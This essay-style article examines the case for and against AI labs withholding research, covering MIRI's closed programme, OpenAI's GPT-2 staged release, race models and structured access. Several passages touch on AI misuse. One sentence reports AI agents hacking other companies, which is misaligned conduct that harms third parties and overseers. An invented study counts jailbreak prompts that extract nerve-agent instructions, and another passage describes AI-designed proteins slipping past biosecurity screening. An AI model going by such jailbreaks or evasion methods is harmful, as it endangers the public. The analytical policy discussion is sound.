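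The policy mainly covered a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. The institute worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Most modern AI systems learn through gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting systems often work well, but it is hard to see how. MIRI hoped to find an entirely different foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start.

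Soares's main safety reason for withholding research was that nobody can foresee where a basic insight will lead, which he illustrated with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the error in a calculation could be, which makes the answer more trustworthy but does not make the computer faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, yet it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning systems that can. MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they turned out to resemble interval arithmetic, but publishing ideas that resembled probability theory might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. It might take years to find out which they resembled, so Soares wanted the option of delaying publication for a very long time.

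He admitted that this worry would matter less if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's ideas would not have time to influence anyone. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close those methods were, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Another reason for secrecy was to let researchers think more freely. Soares said he and his colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose possible misuse they had not yet considered. He argued that researchers who have to ask what is publishable before following a thought will avoid every idea that is only probably safe, possibly including the most important ones. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside without a long process and general agreement. People reported thinking more freely there and having wider-ranging discussions.

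This is weak evidence, since the staff were reporting on themselves and Soares did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings. The claim is still plausible, because many people will try out a foolish or alarming idea only in private. But it mostly supports keeping unfinished work private and then deciding what to release. It is a weaker argument for keeping finished results secret unless someone makes a case for releasing them.

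Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to the public was a poor use of time. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations, and most scientists don't need the notes. This reason is slightly at odds with the fear that MIRI's ideas were dangerous, unless an idea that is useless to nearly everyone now can be important to somebody in ten years.

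He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and it would get less criticism from scientists elsewhere. He hoped to offset only some of the damage to recruitment. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences of such a step.

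### Criticism and replies

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, when the institute was already becoming secretive. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalled that managers had told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to reveal having a secret project. Researchers were instead to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects.

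She left before the 2018 announcement, so her account cannot show how the later policy worked. Her post also made wider claims about the institute's culture and people's mental health. A psychiatrist disputed these in the comments, and she answered her critics in *Occupational Infohazards*. Still, by keeping colleagues apart, the rule she described conflicts with one of Soares's reasons for secrecy, which was to let researchers share ideas freely inside the institute and worry about danger only before sharing them outside. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a digest of writing on the subject, lists this separation among the risks of secrecy, since people who see only their own part of a project may lose sight of its overall goal.

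Defenders of MIRI replied that armies and intelligence agencies also divide up information. If each person knows only what the job requires, a single leak or dishonest employee does less damage. This is a good reason to keep the contents of a project from people who do not need them, but a weaker reason to ban asking. MIRI could have let researchers say that they had a secret project without saying what it was, and an outsider would learn very little about AI from knowing who had one.

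Taylor also found that fear of dangerous ideas could inhibit thought as well as protect it. People discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that serious public discussion might bring it sooner. She became anxious about writing anything critical of the institute. One researcher's memories do not refute what Soares heard from his colleagues, but they suggest that secrecy helps researchers think freely only if they feel able to disagree within the group.

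Outsiders complained that they could not check MIRI's work. Nobody outside the institute knew in detail which ideas it had tried or why they had failed, so other researchers could neither correct its mistakes nor avoid repeating them. Donors had a similar difficulty. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of the institute's outputs and spending over several years. The reader suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least disclose the hours worked and whether the projects were still going.

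A MIRI employee answered that people overestimated how much the institute had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. That fear had led MIRI to adopt its closed stance, the employee said, but the institute had another reason for not publishing full lists of outputs and budgets. It wanted to be free to try many unusual things without justifying each one, and the employee thought donors who preferred a clearly defined product should give it less money. Outsiders had attributed to safety a lack of disclosure that was partly a matter of management style.

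### What became of the programme

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the secret research but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later it dropped the programme as its main effort. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's other leading researcher, no longer had enough hope in it. He was unsure whether the cause was how MIRI had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

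Soares did not list secrecy among the causes of the project's failure, and there is no good way to tell whether he should have. The project was a long shot, and most attempts to replace a field's foundations fail even when the research is public. An outside critic might have found any flaw in the theory sooner. But Soares had observed in 2018 that few people outside the institute understood even its published work, so perhaps no critic would have tried. The case therefore provides little of the data Clark hoped for. Outsiders know that a closed programme failed, but they know too little about its contents to judge whether openness would have saved it or whether its ideas were ever dangerous.

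MIRI still published some research. In 2020 its researchers released work on the mathematics of agency and on reasoning under uncertainty, though MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

MIRI later scaled back its ambitions for alignment research, in 2021 and 2022, while it considered what to do next. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it then made public communication and policy its top priority because its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. They were relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. In October 2026 Soares, by then the institute's president, was still calling on governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI systems, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology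 Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

MIRI wants governments to act, so it has to make its reasons public, and its leaders now criticise other organisations for saying too little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name was published, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) complained about how OpenAI handled an incident in which its AI agents hacked other companies. They thought OpenAI was only partly frank about it at the end of July, and that the public did not learn until August how much worse things were than the first announcements had implied. This complaint is consistent with MIRI's 2018 policy of withholding its research, which was meant to stop ideas for building powerful AI from spreading. An account of what an AI system has done spreads few such ideas, and a government deciding whether to halt training would need it.

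## The case for withholding research to keep a lead

Developers also withhold research that endangers nobody, because publishing it would help their competitors. They argue that this secrecy benefits the public too, because companies will pay for expensive research only if they can profit from it, hostile governments also read published papers, and a careful developer can pause to work on safety only while it is ahead.

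### What a lead is for

OpenAI (2024) described the cost of frontier research in a post about Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing the company. As a nonprofit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2017 its leaders concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, and in December 2018 Musk wrote to them that even several hundred million would not be enough. Investors can supply that much, but they expect a return.

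Secrecy helps produce that return. A laboratory may run dozens of failed experiments before it finds a training method that works, and a rival that reads about the method in a paper can skip the failures. Patents offer little help, since an inventor must publish an invention to patent it and would struggle to prove that a competitor was using it inside a data centre. This is Schumpeter's worry again, but it matters less if the leader has other protection, and a rival still needs computers, data and skilled staff to use what it reads. If employees who change jobs also take methods with them, secrecy may add only months to a lead.

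Governments may want to withhold AI research for national security. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A government that believes this will not want its companies to publish their methods. Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published results on fission. American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, as a bomb began to look feasible.

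Secrecy keeps a method from a hostile state only if the state cannot steal it. Intelligence services can bribe employees or break into networks, which university departments will not do, so a company that publishes nothing but guards its network badly may keep its methods from everyone except the government it most fears. Secret programmes also escape scrutiny at home, because people cannot demand better precautions from a laboratory they do not know about. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in closed cities, and an anthrax leak from the programme killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk.

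A lead can also buy time for safety work, as Bostrom pointed out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Under some conditions, a leader that cares only about profit does best to advance a certain distance beyond what is safe and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

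But outsiders cannot count on that. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Yet the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company told investors this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Companies word investor documents to avoid making promises, so the statement does not prove that Anthropic will continue at full speed.

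Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that in May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI development, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. When Musk left in 2018, he said that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself. Both men responded to their distrust of the leading company by planning another competitor.

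How much a lead helps may also depend on which rival is behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that in this model a wider gap lowers the risk if enmity between the rivals is low, but raises it if enmity is high. This is a problem for the national-security argument, which is mainly about staying ahead of hostile states.

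### OpenAI's stated reasons

Musk complained in his lawsuit that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). OpenAI responded by publishing old emails, so its early reasons for secrecy are unusually well documented.

On 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article that criticised open-source AI. By his summary, if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open code would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share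 the science". Musk replied "Yup". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes the rest of Sutskever's sentence, which called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

Sutskever thus favored openness at first to help OpenAI compete, and secrecy later for safety. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 because it published its work may not have known that its leaders already expected to stop.

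In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce how much it published, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It did not give competition as a reason to publish less. It even promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

In March 2023 OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as reasons for leaving technical details out of its GPT-4 report. It did not say which reason applied to which omission. It said it planned to share more details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh both reasons against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI had not cited competition in 2018, so it may have acquired a new motive since then, or only become more open about an old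 one.

OpenAI soon had a larger secret. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalled that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow convinced him that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. It could have announced the result earlier without disclosing the method, but rivals would then have known that the approach worked. The result was therefore what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, at least to OpenAI's lead.

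### How to tell safety from competition

A developer often has both safety and competitive reasons to keep the same research secret. If it sees a careless rival as the main danger, it will regard anything that helps the rival as dangerous, and will therefore see keeping any trade secret as a safety measure. It may believe this sincerely. To tell which motive is at work, an outsider has to look for cases where the two would lead the developer to act differently.

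One clue to a developer's motive for secrecy is whom it keeps out. A developer worried about misuse can show its work to trustworthy people, including safety researchers at other companies, but one worried about competition will shut out rivals above all, however trustworthy they are. OpenAI sold public access to GPT-4 but hid the model's size. Knowing the size would not have helped a fraudster, who could already use the model. Only an organisation able to train a similar model could have used that information, which suggests that OpenAI was worried more about competition, or about a race, than about fraudsters.

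Another clue to a developer's motive is whether the secrecy ends when the hazard does. Once other laboratories have published an equivalent method, or anyone can download a stronger model, a developer protects nobody by hiding its own version. If it still withholds the details of an old model, safety is probably not the reason. It may want to keep its lead, or it may be hiding its training data because it fears copyright suits.

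A developer's treatment of embarrassing results is perhaps the clearest sign of whether safety motivates its secrecy. A result can be humiliating without being dangerous, so a policy aimed at danger should allow the company to publish a benchmark that its model lost as readily as one that it won. Former researchers alleged that Google DeepMind held back papers in which its own models did worse. If it did, safety cannot explain those decisions. Some facts, however, are both embarrassing and dangerous. If a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards, the developer has good reason to fix the fault before describing it.

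Outsiders can apply these tests only if they know that something is missing, so none of the tests work when a company withholds research without saying so. A mixed motive also does not make a particular secret wrong. If a company withheld a method for making pathogens more dangerous only because it wanted to keep a customer, the public would still be better off. The tests are more useful for deciding how much to believe the company the next time it cites safety.

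### The race to the precipice

A developer can withhold its methods and still disclose how capable its systems are. Whether it should do so depends partly on how rivals would react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study this and finds that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's *s*, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

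A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions if *μ* is small, but usually not if *μ* is large.

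Armstrong and colleagues then looked, under three states of knowledge, for the equilibrium, in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each loss that it turns into a win is worth *se*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

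If each team knows only its own capability *x*, strong teams expect to win and can take precautions, while weak teams take more risks. The equilibrium safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must set its own safety lower by Δ. Its payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so a leader that takes more precautions than that gives the runner-up a reason to overtake. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less, which leaves at least an 80% chance of disaster.

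For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of ability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that does not know whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. The choice between private and public information is closer. With private information, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows. With public information, two strong teams that are nearly level both cut their precautions, and near-ties are more common than races where every team is weak. Public information is still safer in the third row, where ability varies little and enmity is moderate.

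Publishing methods would tend to narrow the gap Δ, and in the model, when capabilities are public, a narrower gap makes the winner less careful. The risk also rises with the number of competitors. With no information, and *μ* and *e* both at 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. This is a reason to worry about founders who enter the race because they distrust the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share more when capability and enmity are low, and noted that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement requires. Companies also test their own models, so complete ignorance is hardly possible anyway.

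### When knowledge makes a race safer

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. They gave each of two competitors a performance *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety, and made the first competitor's chance of winning e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where e is the mathematical constant. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A competitor whose performance is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and 99% when *m* is 50.

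When luck plays a part, public information is still more dangerous than private information in very decisive races with high enmity. It is safer in less decisive races, because close competitors gain little by cutting corners, and competitors who learn that they are far apart relax. In one example with high enmity, the switch happens at *m* = 6. Total ignorance remains at least as safe as private information throughout.

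It is hard to say whether the AI race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and much progress in language models has come from making a known design larger and training it better. But several companies are often close together, and any of them may find the next useful idea.

The same researchers illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But accurate information could also start a race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed Americans how close the Soviet Union was,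 and they launched a satellite of their own four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and did not set off a race.

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because the researchers chose them and because South Africa was hiding from superpowers that could punish it, which isn't much like a race. The missile case is the most instructive for AI companies, because Khrushchev made a vague boast, which may be worse than either keeping quiet or proving the claim.

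In both of these models each side chooses its precautions once, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Each goes slowly because it expects that speeding up would make the other speed up too. If a firm can hide its AI models until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes. Openness about internal capabilities therefore makes it easier for both to go slowly, but if the risk of disaster is low, the firms race whatever they know about each other. The model includes disaster only as a loss of the firms' own future profits.

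One experiment offers support for both secrecy and disclosure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' positions in the race and their rivals' earlier moves helped explain who chose unsafe development, while players' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict it once these were taken into account. News that a rival is ahead could therefore encourage unsafe development. But players also responded to unsafe choices by others, so evidence that rivals were being careful might encourage safer choices, and the study recommends more transparency and monitoring. The results are a limited guide to how companies with billions of dollars at stake would behave, because the players were volunteers in a game.

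A leader can also use withheld research as a bargaining chip. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without an outside enforcer, but only if the leader is willing to share what it has withheld. A race may make the leader less willing, since racing tends to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns.

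### A rumour about the Millennium problems

In September 2026, news of a rival's progress set off a race within days. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training an unusually capable internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and they set the model to work on all those still open. A group of some 10,000 AI agents reached a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, about 88 hours after the effort began. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power, and did so only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one problem.

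The rumour was wrong. It referred to Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes itself. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* summarises a statement in which Buckmaster said the project was not officially Anthropic's either, since Alpöge was working on it in his spare time. Buckmaster had contacted a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain this. OpenAI says it learned what the pair had proved only after it had finished.

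As with the missiles, people who overestimated a rival's progress put more effort into catching up. An accurate announcement might have calmed OpenAI, but the company might also have learned from it which problem to attack. When OpenAI's own agents solved a version of the related problem, staff decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and moved agents to it.

The episode is better evidence that news speeds up a rival than that it makes the rival careless. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation. It might have tried the problems soon even without the news, given how much its model had improved.

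Fear of losing priority can make people hide work for longer or publish it before it is ready. Understanding AI argues that if everyone behaved like OpenAI, mathematicians would have to keep their results secret until publication. But Buckmaster released rough drafts of three papers the night before OpenAI's announcement, and in October others hurried out AI-assisted work when they heard that OpenAI was about to publish hundreds of proofs.

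Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI also offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on its result. It would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, however, and said this was because he worked for a competitor.

### Pachocki's figures on pretraining

In November 2026 Pachocki disclosed measurements that AI companies usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is about pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower score is better.

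Pachocki reported that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to about 0.76 for the model that began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

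He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI disclosed the scores without explaining how it had achieved them, so the essay shows how a company can disclose its progress while protecting its methods.

Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models on the same test, and thezvi called on Anthropic to do the same. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who argued that OpenAI's decision proved the numbers could not be very commercially sensitive. It does not prove this, because a company with an impressive score has less to lose by publishing it than one with a poor score. Thezvi notes that Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to wait, since it had just listed its shares and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

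Perplexity scores are an incomplete guide to capability. Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Reasoning also makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki admits. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's own graph shows GPT-5.2 scoring barely better than GPT-4 after almost three years, although it was much more capable. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still race to make its models more capable in other ways.

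Fudenberg and Koh's result supports Pachocki's decision, since firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if they can see who is speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues' model is a reason for caution, because companies that learn they are nearly level may cut their precautions. An agreed limit would reduce that danger, but Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Without an agreed limit, a competitor that reads the essay learns what score to beat and has no new obligation to slow down.

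## The case for disclosing to some people and not to others

Pachocki made his scores public but shared his methods with nobody outside OpenAI. Developers can also divide research more finely, so that the public reads one part, vetted researchers read more, and a regulator reads nearly all of it. Supporters of selective disclosure think it is more useful to ask who should get what, when, and on what terms than to argue over whether to publish.

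The case for openness partly supports selective disclosure, since safety researchers and legislators usually do not need to know how a model was made. Some developers already do this. Anthropic gave the full Mythos model to chosen partners, selected experts have reviewed unpublished proofs, and outside evaluators embedded in a company see things that no customer does.

### GPT-2's staged release

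OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI released only a small version and a technical paper because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI knew that other laboratories could reproduce it, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that researchers would have time to discuss the consequences.

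In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions and watches for harm between steps.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Kept back the dataset, the training code and the larger models |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger models with selected partners |
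| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Before the May step, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much work a human still had to do, and how soon others would publish something similar. It also looked for signs of misuse and asked how much demand there was for harmless uses. Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased model, examining questions such as how biased it was and how useful it would be to terrorists.

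In August OpenAI reported that a study by its partner Cornell had made it more cautious about releasing GPT-2. In the study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. By November Cornell had also asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI felt more inclined to release it.

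But a developer that compares each model only with the one before may approve several small increases whose total it would have refused. From the May version to the November version, credibility rose by 0.84 points, over four times as much as in the last step alone.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda by producing versions for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, then on a website with a million human posts and 1,000 by GPT-2, it would correctly flag 950 posts and wrongly flag 50,000. Fewer than one in 50 of the flagged posts would be by GPT-2.

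OpenAI saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. This does not show that the staged release prevented misuse. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse a model whose text often drifted off topic, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

The delay also depended on other people's restraint. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Crootof (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, had planned to publish his copy of the full model but decided not to, because he wanted to help establish norms for release. If he had published it, OpenAI's schedule would have made little difference, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

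### What critics said about GPT-2

According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the reaction from academics in the field was largely negative.

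The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI had withheld the model. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full version before outside researchers could, and had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for the practice of reporting a flaw to the company that can repair it and publishing only after the repair. The EFF pointed out that nobody could repair society's vulnerability to fake news the way a company repairs a security flaw, and that OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

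In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know about Photoshop trust photographs less, so publicity is a defence against deceptive technology. Zhang thought GPT-2 belonged in that category. He would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date.

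His distinction is useful, though easily made fakes can do harm even when everyone knows about them, because people may stop believing true reports too. OpenAI's choice of journalists is harder to defend, because a developer that shows a model to only a few people should begin with those who can test its claims.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that the GPT-2 plan relied on the wrong kind of control, which he calls selective disclosure: OpenAI was choosing which information to release. This works for facts, because a government can reveal how many warheads it has and hide other facts. With instructions and software, users either know too little to do anything or know enough to do harm as well as good. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including the things OpenAI wanted people to do.

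Microsoft researchers had the same difficulty with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies could be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Only people who could replace that code could use DialoGPT, and a substitute found online gave them full use of it.

A developer can avoid this choice by keeping the model file on its own computers and letting people use the model over the internet, under conditions. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it requires two kinds of control.

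Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 under such controls, it allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case on sensitive uses such as writing social media posts. It could watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later. A second kind of control stops people from altering or copying the model, since anyone who can retrain it can remove its safeguards. A developer has to protect the weights from theft and may limit how many questions each user can ask, because a rival could train a copy on the answers.

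Structured access can also serve safety research. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers might be allowed to examine the model more closely if they promised not to pass on anything that would help someone rebuild it.

Unlike publication, this arrangement lets a developer withdraw access if a danger appears later, and users can't pass the model on because they don't have the file. But it is also an ordinary way to sell software, and Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI had commercial reasons for choosing it. A company's use of it is therefore weak evidence of its motives unless outside researchers also get access.

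### A ladder for research results

Structured access is less useful for research papers, because someone who has read about a method already knows it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for such work, to let outsiders check the evidence for a safety claim without giving them a dangerous capability or a trade secret. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug.

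Suppose a team tries 5,000 prompts on two chatbots and finds 45 that reliably produce instructions for making a nerve agent, 40 on the first chatbot and five on the second. The prompts and answers are dangerous, but the statistics seem harmless.

| Level | What the researchers do | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Release code, data and overall results | Publish the success rates and explain how the team chose and scored the prompts |
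| L1: public with redactions | Remove dangerous details and record why | Publish the paper without the 45 prompts and the answers |
| L2: controlled access | Share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, on agreed terms | Give the prompts to another team that wants to repeat the test |
| L3: delayed release | Announce the restriction now and release the material later | Publish the prompts once both companies have fixed the fault |

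The study can use all four levels at once, because L1 concerns what the team shows, L2 who sees it, and L3 when. Even the statistics could help an attacker. If one chatbot gives in eight times as often as the other, an attacker can learn from the figures which one to try first, so the team might withhold the chatbots' names until the companies have fixed the problems.

Navaie also proposes that a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert decide on each restriction. The committee would complete a form covering who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. An incomplete form would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The members would sign a public log of the kinds of material they are withholding, and anyone could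 appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision. Rules like these would have made wartime secrecy orders much easier to lift.

The form works better for safety concerns than for commercial ones. Its first question is about misuse, and a company that wants only to protect a trade secret cannot answer it honestly, even though Navaie designed the levels for trade secrets too. The public log also works only if a team can safely disclose what kind of thing it is withholding. That is safe for the 45 prompts, but not for an idea hazard, where the disclosure may reveal the idea.

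Controlled access helps only if somebody wants to check the work. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone. He describes the scheme as a proposal because nobody has tested whether it makes research more reliable.

### Microsoft's protein-design paper

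Biologists have used a similar scheme. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for the genes of toxins and dangerous germs. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes how a team that included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. The variants had different sequences from the originals but might have kept their function, and the screening software did not consistently catch them.

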